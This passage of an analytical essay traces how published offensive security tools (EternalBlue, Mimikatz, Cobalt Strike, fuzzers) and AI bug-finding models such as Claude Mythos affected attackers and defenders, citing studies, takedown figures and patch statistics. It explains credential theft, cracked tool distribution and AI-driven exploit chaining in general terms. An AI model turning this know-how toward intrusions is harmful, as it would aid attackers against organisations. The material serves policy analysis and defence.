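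The warnings about amateurs were only partly right. Criminals did adopt EternalBlue, but the US government blamed states for the two attacks that made it famous, naming North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya two months later. Both countries already had skilled hackers, so the leak may have saved them time more than it gave them an ability they lacked. Mirai did more to widen access, but the operators behind its most disruptive public attack already knew how to run a botnet.

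Attacks did more than publication to get these weaknesses fixed. The attack on Krebs had led internet providers to begin removing Mirai before Jha released the code. Microsoft attributed the rush to install its March patch to WannaCry rather than to the leak four weeks earlier. Many English hospitals had remained vulnerable despite the patch and two official alerts. On the evening of 14 May, two days after WannaCry struck, only 44% of general practices had installed the necessary patches.

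## Mimikatz, Cobalt Strike and the dispute over publishing intrusion tools

NotPetya reached patched computers with logins it stole using Mimikatz, a program that recovers login secrets from Windows computers an intruder already controls. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, lets a tester direct many compromised computers from one place. By 2019, state and criminal groups were using both tools so widely that security professionals were arguing in public about whether anyone should publish such tools.

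### Delpy's demonstration

Windows asks people to log in once and then opens shared files and other services without asking again. To do this, it keeps their login secrets in memory, including a hash, a scrambled form of the password that other Windows machines accept in its place. Some versions also kept the password itself. Anyone who can read that memory can therefore log in elsewhere as any recent user of the computer.

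Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, began writing Mimikatz in 2007. In 2011 he told Microsoft that Windows kept passwords in a recoverable form. The company answered that an attacker would already need control of the machine to recover them, and Delpy released a working program that May. In *mimikatz 2.0*, the slides for a talk, Delpy (2014) called Mimikatz "not a hacking tool (seriously)" and asked whether his listeners had ever tried to get action, or a budget, by describing a "theoretical" risk. Moore had defended Metasploit in much the same way.

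Intruders adopted Mimikatz within months of its release. In 2011 they used it to obtain administrators' logins at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month of the intrusion, according to the *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools*, which the NCSC and the cybersecurity agencies of four other countries wrote in 2018.

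The source code came out later. SecurityWeek's *The 'Katz' Out of the Bag* says that in 2011, before a talk on Mimikatz, Delpy returned to his Moscow hotel room and found a stranger in a dark suit typing on his laptop. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post defending publication, says "clandestine services" stole the program and Delpy then released it as open source. If so, at least one government had the code before the public did.

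Once the code was public, anyone could build their own version or add functions to it. The makers of Metasploit and PowerShell Empire, another free testing tool, built Mimikatz into their products. The five agencies saw both organized criminals and state-sponsored groups using it widely. The American non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) describes an ordinary case in *Mimikatz*. An intruder entered a local government's network through a supplier, took passwords with Mimikatz, reached accounts with administrative privileges and copied files from shared drives.

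Attackers already had alternatives, which limits how much of this harm Mimikatz added. Researchers had known since 1997 that a stolen hash could be used in place of a password, and a free toolkit for reusing hashes was available by 2008. Mimikatz also recovered readable passwords, which work even on systems that do not accept a hash, and it combined several techniques in one reliable program. This probably saved skilled groups time, but it was much more useful to intruders who could take over one computer and did not understand how Windows handles logins.

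### How long Windows took to change

Microsoft responded with three main protections. It stopped keeping readable passwords in memory. It added LSA protection, which prevents untrusted programs from reading the memory of the Local Security Authority, the part of Windows that checks logins. It also added Credential Guard, which moves hashes and similar secrets into an isolated area that malware can't read even with administrator rights. The table shows how many years each took to become a default setting.

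| Protection | First available | On by default | Years from availability to default | Years after Mimikatz's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readable passwords in memory | 2013 | 2013 | 0 | 2 |
| LSA protection, new company PCs | 2013 | 2022 | 9 | 11 |
| LSA protection, new home PCs | 2013 | 2024 | 11 | 13 |
| Credential Guard, Windows 11 Enterprise | 2015 | 2022 | 7 | 11 |
| Credential Guard, Windows Server | 2016 | 2024 | 8 | 13 |

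The first change applied to Windows 8.1 and later. Owners of older systems had to install an update and then turn the protection on themselves. Microsoft announced the defaults for company PCs in September 2022 and later extended LSA protection to new consumer devices (*New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape*, 2024).

Compatibility explains part of the delay. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* lists older login methods that the feature blocks, and applications that depend on them stop working. Microsoft therefore lets administrators turn Credential Guard off, and a computer where it was explicitly disabled keeps that setting after an upgrade. In October 2022 a Microsoft employee explained that upgrading to the new Windows 11 would turn on Credential Guard, but that LSA protection would come on only with a clean installation, so many existing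 computers gained only Credential Guard.

Credential Guard also requires suitable hardware and an Enterprise or Education license, so a small firm running Windows Pro normally does not have it. It does not protect the account database on a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole network. Microsoft expects persistent attackers to move to other techniques.

scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, an outline of the arguments on each side, credits Mimikatz with bringing about both LSA protection and Credential Guard. The sequence supports this, because Windows had accepted stolen hashes for well over a decade before Microsoft built either. But Microsoft was also responding to attacks. The five agencies wrote that the use of Mimikatz in compromises around the world, rather than its publication, had prompted organizations to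 reconsider their defenses.

How much the changes reduced attackers' success is unknown. Microsoft cites a 58% drop in security incidents from the protections built into Windows 11, but the figure covers many features and comes from a survey published in February 2022, before Credential Guard was turned on by default.

### Vetted buyers and cracked copies

The American programmer Raphael Mudge first sold Cobalt Strike in 2012. A tester installs a small program on each compromised computer, and the program contacts the tester's command-and-control server to collect instructions and return results. Testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate a patient intruder and see whether the client's security staff notice.

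Unlike Delpy, the makers of Cobalt Strike tried to choose their users by checking buyers and refusing some foreign customers. This was close to what Donn Parker had wanted for SATAN, but it failed on a large scale because criminals circulated cracked copies with the license checks removed. *Misconceptions* says that by 2019 most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running clearly cracked versions, though it gives no count.

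The security company Recorded Future counted the command-and-control servers that malware operators set up in 2020. Cobalt Strike accounted for 13.5% of them, and Cobalt Strike and Metasploit together for about a quarter, according to IT Services Hungary's *Cybercriminals are using security tools to facilitate attacks*. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that several of the operators were state-sponsored groups engaged in espionage. The count shows that Cobalt Strike was popular with attackers, but not how many victims each server had. Some of the servers may have belonged to authorized testers, since a licensed copy and a cracked one look much alike from outside.

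A single careless or dishonest customer can defeat vetting. The developer of Shellter, a commercial program that helps testers get their software past antivirus products, also vets buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* (2025) reports that criminals had been using Shellter since late April 2025 to deliver programs that steal passwords and other data. The developer said that a customer had leaked its copy. It also criticized the researchers at Elastic Security Labs, who had found the campaigns, for taking months to tell it.

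Vetting still had some effect, because criminals could get a new version only through a buyer until someone cracked it. The company could also refuse updates to a customer it caught passing the software on. Delpy had no such control over Mimikatz. How long vetting delayed criminals is hard to judge, because nobody has published how long each version stayed out of their hands.

### The crackdown and the substitutes

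On 31 March 2023, Fortra, which now owns Cobalt Strike, obtained an order from a federal court in New York together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals and health companies share information about threats. The order let them seize internet addresses that criminals used with cracked copies of the tool and get hosting companies to disconnect the criminals' servers. Part of their case was copyright, because the criminals' software contained Microsoft's code. Microsoft linked ransomware gangs that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on health organizations in over 19 countries.

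In June 2024 police followed with an operation that Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. Within a week, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 (86%) of them. In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that the average time between detecting a copy and getting it taken down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

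Fortra was measuring its own campaign and could count only the copies of Cobalt Strike it found, so operators who hid their servers better would have made the campaign look more successful. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about intrusions, because attackers had other tools, some of them free. At the start of 2021, Recorded Future had predicted that they would adopt Sliver, Mythic, Covenant and Octopus C2. In August 2022, Microsoft reported that state and criminal groups were using Sliver, which the security company Bishop Fox gives away, alongside Cobalt Strike or in its place. That year criminals also began using Brute Ratel, another commercial product whose seller vets buyers, and cracked copies soon circulated.

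These moves came before the court order, so the crackdown can't have started them, though it gave attackers another reason to switch. Attackers probably first switched because detection had improved. By then defenders had years of practice at recognizing Cobalt Strike, while many had never seen Sliver.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups use cracked copies and each has a 20% chance of a successful intrusion in a given month, for an expected 20 intrusions. A crackdown then takes the copies away from 80 groups. If all 80 switch to a substitute that works 18% of the time, they carry out 14.4 intrusions. Adding 4 from the groups that kept their copies gives 18.4, a fall of 8%. If half of the 80 give up instead, the total is 11.2, a fall of 44%. The number of copies falls by 80% in both cases. Measuring the benefit would require finding out what the groups did next, and no study of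 that accompanied Fortra's figure.

Investigators in the crackdown could find hundreds of servers in many countries because the operators were all running versions of the same product, which confirmed one point in favor of shared tools.

### The quarrel of 2019 and 2020

People had worried about such tools for years. In his 2017 conference talk *Good tools gone bad*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos described them as a boon for defenders that also let adversaries attack faster than many organizations could handle. The argument became much angrier in late 2019, mostly on Twitter, after Andrew Thompson published an essay against unrestricted release. Thompson worked for FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated breaches for its clients, so he had seen many intrusions firsthand.

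Thompson objected to putting the tools on the open internet, not to testing or to the tools themselves. In scriptjunkie's summary, this gives attackers free, disposable capabilities that nobody can trace to them. According to *Misconceptions*, Thompson thought there was "no viable justification" for posting them there.

Richard Bejtlich, formerly Mandiant's chief security officer, argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that publishing tools undercut the security community's long-standing aim of making intrusions more expensive. Attackers once had to fund the development of their tools, and testers and researchers were now doing it for them. Publication also gave every criminal abilities that might otherwise have been limited to a few elite groups, and investigators can learn little about who used a tool that anyone can download. Bejtlich accepted that tests teach defenders something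 and that nobody can draw a clear line between offensive and defensive software. He doubted that anyone could stop publication, and asked only that developers release advice on detection along with their tools.

Opponents of restriction replied that attackers would write their own tools. The researcher Amit Serper argued that groups without PowerShell Empire would build something unknown, as they often did already. *Misconceptions* added that good security products recognize the popular tools, so an intruder who uses one unchanged saves effort but is more likely to be caught. It also said that restriction would hurt the weakest organizations most, because they could no longer test their own security. One of its examples is poor, because it credits the leak of EternalBlue with helping careful organizations get ahead of WannaCry, when Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak.

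daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, written in support of Thompson, called the claim that attackers would build their own the best argument on the other side. He accepted that they would, and answered that they have limited money and staff. A gang that spends six months writing a remote-control program has six months less for attacks. The work-averse model that Allodi and colleagues tested on exploits points the same way, since attackers there put off development while an old exploit still pays. The reply applies with less force to a well-funded intelligence service.

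He also doubted that most companies could write detection rules for a new tool, since in his experience they could barely manage basic security, and he proposed a survey to find out. Bejtlich cited a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner of 3,160 organizations that had a chief information officer, in which 35% had no cybersecurity staff. The figure suggests that many organizations depend on others to turn published tools into defenses, though those without security staff can still benefit if their antivirus vendor studies the tools.

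daniel-infosec suggested treating tools like medicines, with some available to anyone and others only to people who have shown the competence and ethics to use them. scriptjunkie's outline raises several objections. If most testers may have a tool, criminals will get it too. A rule against code that hides its activity would also cover programs such as Skype and much security software. A voluntary code of restraint would change little, because the people who publish tools already believe in publishing them. The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike support the first objection, though a restricted tool can still be less common among attackers than a free one.

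Others tried to state when publication is justified. The security writer Daniel Miessler favored more tools wherever an organization, city or country could learn from them, and was willing to discuss controls where they could not. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill proposed questions for an author to ask before each release, such as whether an average attacker would find the method anyway and whether publication would bring a patch sooner.

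Caudill's questions have mixed answers for Mimikatz in 2011. There was no patch, because Microsoft did not consider the behavior a flaw, and few attackers of average skill would have worked out the method alone. But private reporting had failed, and Microsoft fixed the readable passwords in new versions of Windows two years after the tool's release. An owner who replaced computers regularly was better off after a few years, but the fix came too late for DigiNotar, which was breached in 2011.

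### Which tools attackers chose

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, wrote that "very little evidence" existed for either view in this argument (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). To supply some, he made a public map of which groups used which open-source tools.

Most earlier evidence came from investigators' reports, which tend to name whole programs. Litvak also looked for fragments, because malware authors often copy a library (ready-made code) into their own programs, where it is easy to miss. Litvak's *The OST map* describes how he compiled well-known projects with many different settings to produce the patterns of machine code each could leave behind, then searched for those patterns in Intezer's database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from existing reports. ZDNet's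 *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129 tools, 20 more than that sum.

Groups ranging from ordinary criminals to government teams used these tools. The most popular were libraries for running code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving through a network. Litvak also saw that the weakest groups pasted in code they did not understand and often left telltale text behind, while better ones adapted what they took and combined it with their own programs.

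Attackers rarely used public programs for stealing stored credentials, which Litvak put in a separate category from Mimikatz. He thought this was because criminal forums already offered better ones. Attackers also rarely used tools that took real understanding to operate, even if the tools were powerful.

For Thompson and Bejtlich, the map confirms that published work is widely used in real attacks. Litvak told The Daily Swig that limited resources give criminal gangs a strong motive to use public tools instead of building their own, which is the saving Bejtlich described. The neglect of complicated tools also fits this explanation, because a gang that could easily write its own software should have little trouble operating someone else's.

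Turla, a state-linked espionage group, fits the economic argument less well. For two years it had used Metasploit to gain initial access to victims' systems, although it had the skill to write its own programs. Litvak explained that if the attack failed, the victim would find only a tool that anyone might have used. This supports Bejtlich's complaint about attribution, but it also means that Turla valued the tool mainly as a disguise.

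The evidence on credential stealers supports Serper's side. The criminal market had supplied better ones than the researchers had, so withholding the researchers' versions would have achieved almost nothing. But Litvak's results show this for only one category of tool, and it would be rash to assume that criminals would have matched Mimikatz or Cobalt Strike as easily.

Litvak also showed that copied code can expose the attackers who copy it. He used his code patterns to write detection rules, which attackers find harder to evade than rules based on text. In June 2020, Intezer searched for tools that used one library and found many belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean group, that security products had almost entirely missed. This is good evidence that shared code helps detection, but the library had been public all along, and the tools went unnoticed until a specialist company looked for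 them.

The map records only which tools groups used, so it can't show whether a group broke into more places after adopting a tool, or what it would have done without one. Litvak began with leading projects, so his sample overstates how often attackers adopt an average release. Malware databases also contain only what somebody caught. If public tools are easier to detect, groups that use them will be overrepresented, and a group with good private tools may be missing altogether. Litvak was undecided about publication. He told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on its benefits, and that he had doubts about complete remote-control packages, which give an intruder everything needed for the next attack.

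### Advice to authors, and what changed

Litvak suggested that developers make their tools harder for attackers to adopt by adding complexity, which attackers avoided, or at least easier to recognize by scattering unusual values through the code. Mimikatz, for example, can forge the tickets that prove a login on a Windows network, and by default it gives them an implausibly long lifetime, which defenders can look for. But complexity also deters administrators of small networks who want to run a test, and a competent attacker can remove an unusual value.

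Interviews with people who write proof-of-concept code suggest why advice of this kind spreads slowly. Personal motives, the software vendor's response and past experience strongly influenced whether they published. Practitioners who thought like attackers and those who thought like defenders tolerated different levels of risk and prioritized different values. A researcher rebuffed by a vendor, as Delpy was by Microsoft, may therefore weigh the same facts differently from an investigator who has spent the year responding to intrusions that used Mimikatz. The interviews can explain such decisions, but self-reported reasons can't show whether publication raised or lowered the number of intrusions. People who write exploit code may also differ from those who build tools like Cobalt Strike.

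Language models weaken the argument that a technique's complexity protects defenders. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's attack simulation team, says that sharing tools among professionals usually does more good than harm, but he is not sure this will stay true for much longer. Less experienced attackers once had to read a description carefully, build a laboratory and fix their mistakes before they could use a new technique, which gave defenders time. Fussell thinks models trained on the published research are now removing that delay. He expects researchers to move their newest work into invitation-only groups and to hold back code at conferences.

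He concedes that newcomers would then find it harder to enter the field, and that security companies that base detection rules on public research would need private partnerships to keep up. Cobalt Strike's history suggests another problem. When a tool leaks from a closed group, attackers get it before most defenders have had a chance to study it.

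## Fuzzers, the bug finders that defenders adopted

SATAN, Metasploit and Mimikatz all work on systems already in use. A fuzzer, which repeatedly feeds a program malformed input to see what makes it crash, can also test software before its release. A crash often means that the program has mishandled its memory, a mistake that an attacker may be able to use to break in. The best-known fuzzers are free, so intruders can run them too, but Google and other software makers have built them into routine testing.

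### From random input to AFL

In 1990 Barton Miller and his colleagues fed random strings of characters to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026). But random input rarely tests a program deeply. An image viewer, for example, will reject a random file at its first check, so most of its code never runs.

AFL, which Michal Zalewski released in 2013, gets further by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. It starts from a few sample inputs, changes one slightly and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, AFL saves the input for a person to examine. If the program takes a branch that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds the input to its collection and later alters it too. An input that passes the first check becomes the starting point for attempts on the second, without AFL needing a description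 of the file format.

### Heartbleed and OSS-Fuzz

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let a stranger read parts of a server's memory, which could include its private keys. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flaw had been in the code for two years and affected about two million servers. Heartbleed has since become a standard demonstration of what fuzzers can find.

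In December 2016 Google opened OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source projects continuously. Its partners included the Core Infrastructure Initiative, an industry fund created after the Heartbleed bug. A project's developers write small programs, called fuzz targets, that pass the fuzzer's input to parts of their software. Google rebuilds the software, normally once a day, and runs the fuzzers on its own machines. When a target crashes, the developers receive a private report with the input that caused the crash. The report becomes public 30 days after a fix, or 90 days after discovery if that comes sooner.

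Five months after the service launched, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that it had 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs and 264 potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, the date of the latest count on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 participating projects in August 2025.

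Most of these bugs would be of limited use to an intruder. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) classified 23,907 of them and found that 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% let input overwrite memory outside its allotted space, which can allow an attacker to run code. Developers fixed those in a median of 2.8 days, compared with 5.3 days for all fixed bugs.

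The median for fixed bugs leaves out the 22% of bugs that developers had not fixed when Ding and Le Goues collected their data. If those are included, developers fixed about 71% of bugs within 90 days.

Finding a bug can take much longer than fixing it. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) found that bugs had existed for a median of 324 days when detected, but that developers fixed them a median of two days later. Ding and Le Goues put the median time to detection at five days. They counted from when Google's tests showed that a newer version had started to crash, while Keller and colleagues traced each bug back to the code change that probably caused it, which could be older than the fuzz target or the project's enrollment. Keller and colleagues could trace only about 8,100 of 44,102 reports that far, so 324 days is a rough figure, but it suggests that an attacker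 with the same free fuzzer often had months in which to find the bug first.

### Known bugs are cheap and new ones expensive

Whether attackers can win that race depends partly on how much computing it takes to find each new bug. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran AFL and a similar fuzzer, libFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by treating two machines, for example, as one working twice as fast.

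Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again. By this estimate, 512 machines could repeat nearly six hours of one machine's work in under a minute. Finding additional bugs took far more computing, because the number of machines had to grow exponentially for the number of bugs found to grow linearly.

The first result is almost true by construction, given how Böhme and Falk modeled extra machines. The second depends on how bugs are distributed. If a random input has probability pᵢ of triggering bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

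S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

As long as a bug is unlikely to turn up, doubling the number of inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding it, much as a second lottery ticket doubles the chance of winning. But the fuzzer finds the common bugs first. If each remaining bug is half as likely to appear as the one before it, each takes about twice as many inputs to find. This exponential growth depends on some bugs being rarer than others, and Böhme and Falk's experiments suggest that a few are very common and many are very rare.

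As a hypothetical example, suppose one machine finds 10 bugs in a program in a month, and each doubling of the number of machines adds one more. A software maker that fuzzes the program on 1,000 machines for a month finds about 20 bugs and fixes them all. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer on the fixed program. Because each random input is a separate draw, the attacker's run in effect continues the maker's. If the maker tried n inputs, and S(n) is the number of bugs that n inputs can be expected to find, then the attacker's m further inputs can be expected to find S(n + m) − S(n) new bugs.

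| Attacker's machines | Bugs found in a month if the maker never fuzzed | New bugs found in a month after the maker's fixes | Time to repeat the maker's month of fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 0.01 | 100 months |
| 100 | 16.6 | 0.14 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 23.3 | 3.5 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 26.6 | 6.7 | 7 hours |

An attacker with a tenth as many machines as the maker would find about 17 bugs in the untested program and almost none in the fixed one. Even with a hundred times as many machines, the attacker would find fewer than seven bugs in the fixed program. The maker therefore gains much more by fuzzing first than the attacker can gain by buying computers. But fuzzing never makes the program safe, because an attacker with as many machines as the maker can expect to find one new bug, which may be enough for an attack.

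The last column matters when users do not yet have the fixed version, because an attacker with ten times the maker's machines can rediscover everything the maker found in three days.

Both sides use the same fuzzer in this example. Security researchers who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer, such as one that uses the structure of the input, can reduce the computing power needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a better tool than the maker's could find bugs that the maker's month of testing had almost no chance of reaching. Böhme and Falk also assumed that every machine instantly shares its useful inputs with the others. In a trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs did little better than fuzzers that ignored coverage, meaning the parts of the code that each input reaches. Real attackers and makers would both need more computing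 power than the model predicts.

OSS-Fuzz also found many easy bugs early. Shirai and colleagues studied 878 projects and found that 36% had a bug detected in their first fuzzing session and 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then settled at a median of about 2%. It stayed above zero partly because developers keep adding code. An earlier study attributed 77% of some 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent changes, so a developer who fuzzes a program once and then stops will soon lose the advantage.

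### Why software makers could make better use of the tool

SATAN and Metasploit helped defenders only if the owner of each system acted on the results, and many owners were slow to do so. By contrast, developers can run a fuzzer on their own software and fix the bugs it finds, which protects everyone who installs the next version.

If the maker finds a bug before release, nobody needs to install a patch. Microsoft used its own fuzzer, SAGE, as the last check on Windows 7, and it still found a third of all the bugs discovered, according to Keller and colleagues. Unlike AFL, SAGE analyzed the program to construct its inputs. Its developers estimated that it saved Microsoft millions of dollars by avoiding security updates for more than a billion computers.

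Those savings gave Microsoft a reason to pay for the testing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of machines, staff and bug reports with the cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented. The owner of a camera in the Mirai botnet had no such incentive. Volunteers who write open-source software don't save much money by fuzzing either, but Google lets them use its machines for free.

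The fuzzer's results are also more useful to the developer than to an attacker. An input that reliably causes a crash helps the developer find the bug and later check that the fix works. An attacker with the same input still has to determine whether the bug is exploitable and then write exploit code, whereas Metasploit came with exploits already written.

These are good reasons to think that fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers, and the table shows how large the benefit could be. But Google's totals count bugs removed, including any that attackers would never have found or used.

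### Abandoned software, missing patches and invisible flaws

A free fuzzer does little for a project without an active developer. Ding and Le Goues found 5,148 unfixed bugs in OSS-Fuzz's public reports, half of which had been open for more than 437 days. OSS-Fuzz could not reliably reproduce just over half of the unfixed bugs, and some of those may not have been real faults. The rest included reproducible bugs that anyone could look up after the 90-day deadline.

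Even active projects have to keep their fuzz targets current. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that about 5% of targets lose more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzers reached stayed almost constant. Enrollment in OSS-Fuzz is therefore weak evidence that a program has been thoroughly tested. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) found at least ten bug reports for only 563 of 1,311 projects. Some of the others had joined recently, but the researchers thought finding almost no bugs over a long period probably meant a poor setup rather than clean code.

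In July 2026 Google began a trial in which it attaches AI-written patches to some reports of memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Google tests each patch, and its engineers also review them during the trial. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledged in *From Finding to Fixing* that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers. A project still needs someone to accept the patch and publish a new version.

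Developers sometimes add a security fix to a project's main code but not to a version they have released. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) says that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. An attacker who finds one can study the published fix to learn about a flaw in software that people are still running.

Owners may also not know they need an update. Ding and Le Goues could match only 98 of their 23,907 bugs to entries in the CVE list, which many security scanners rely on. They may have missed some matches, and most of the bugs were minor, but thousands of more serious ones had no entry either. The Kenna study covered only flaws on the CVE list, so it would have missed most of these bugs too. Cameras with no update service, and old hospital equipment like the machines that WannaCry locked, don't benefit from a fix in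 the original code.

Fuzzers also miss whole kinds of flaws. Most look for crashes and similar signals, so a program that shows one customer another customer's records without crashing appears to be working. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) cites the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, who reported that most of its vulnerabilities are mistakes in logic that an attacker can turn into memory errors, and that few begin as memory errors. Developers can write checks for particular mistakes, but usually only after someone has recognized the danger. For example, Google's work on catching Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, came in December 2021, when attackers were already exploiting it.

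*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) notes that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs, or one that appears only on a type of computer it isn't testing. OpenSSL, the library that contained the Heartbleed bug, had another memory flaw for about two decades. Google said the fuzz targets people had written could not have found it, according to The Hacker News (2024). OSS-Fuzz found the flaw after Google started using language models to write more targets.

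AI systems that read code can look for flaws that produce no crash. The data-transfer program curl, whose developers fuzz it continuously, joined one such service, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, in the autumn of 2026. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the first report listed 45 possible vulnerabilities, 44 rated low severity and one medium. Years of fuzzing and human review had evidently left many flaws in curl, though perhaps few dangerous ones.

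## Claude Mythos and the restricted release of AI bug finders

In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for computers working without human help. Seven machines had to find flaws in software written for the event, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

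In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, competing systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the event, describes it as the largest competition so far for systems that do this on their own. The organizers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had first reported 77% and 61%, based on a count of 70 planted flaws. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful result cost about $152 in computing.

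These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a software maker using only one should expect less. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs. They wrote no patches for the six flaws in C programs, where the memory errors that fuzzers look for are common. DARPA published four of the systems that day and promised the rest within weeks, so anyone, including intruders, could run them. Eight months later Anthropic chose instead to restrict the release of its model Claude Mythos.

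### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The company's reasons, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), were that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have such models. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to fix its flaws before then.

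Eleven organizations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Mythos reads code, so it can find flaws that fuzzers miss even when they run the flawed code. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Another flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let a stranger crash any machine running it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, a step that people have to do themselves when they use a fuzzer.

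Maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check that the details match it once Anthropic publishes them.

### Found, confirmed and patched

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported in its first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

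Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, moved more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. Outside security firms tried to reproduce the findings, judged how serious they were and wrote reports for the maintainers. The November column below comes from the running totals on Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May, flaws Mythos rated high or critical | 2 November, all severities |
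|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 (14% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The stages do not follow strictly from one another. By November Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The May figures for reported and patched flaws also use reviewers' or maintainers' ratings where available.

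The confirmation rate is the most favorable figure in the table, and it includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Reviewers agreed that a flaw was serious less often than they agreed it was real. In May, 62% of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical kept that rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) shows that maintainers were stricter. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also notes that Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which the developers accepted one. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so has some interest in a rival source looking unreliable, but he took the ratings from Anthropic's own ledger.

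In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 of these flaws by then, so the average presumably covers the quickest repairs. The median for OSS-Fuzz similarly left out unfixed bugs. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most of the usual 90 days before disclosure remained.

The share patched was no higher in November, though new reports kept arriving and the two columns cover different severities. Around the start of September, Garrity counted about 2,300 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had heard about or fixed. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 27% of them after about two more months.

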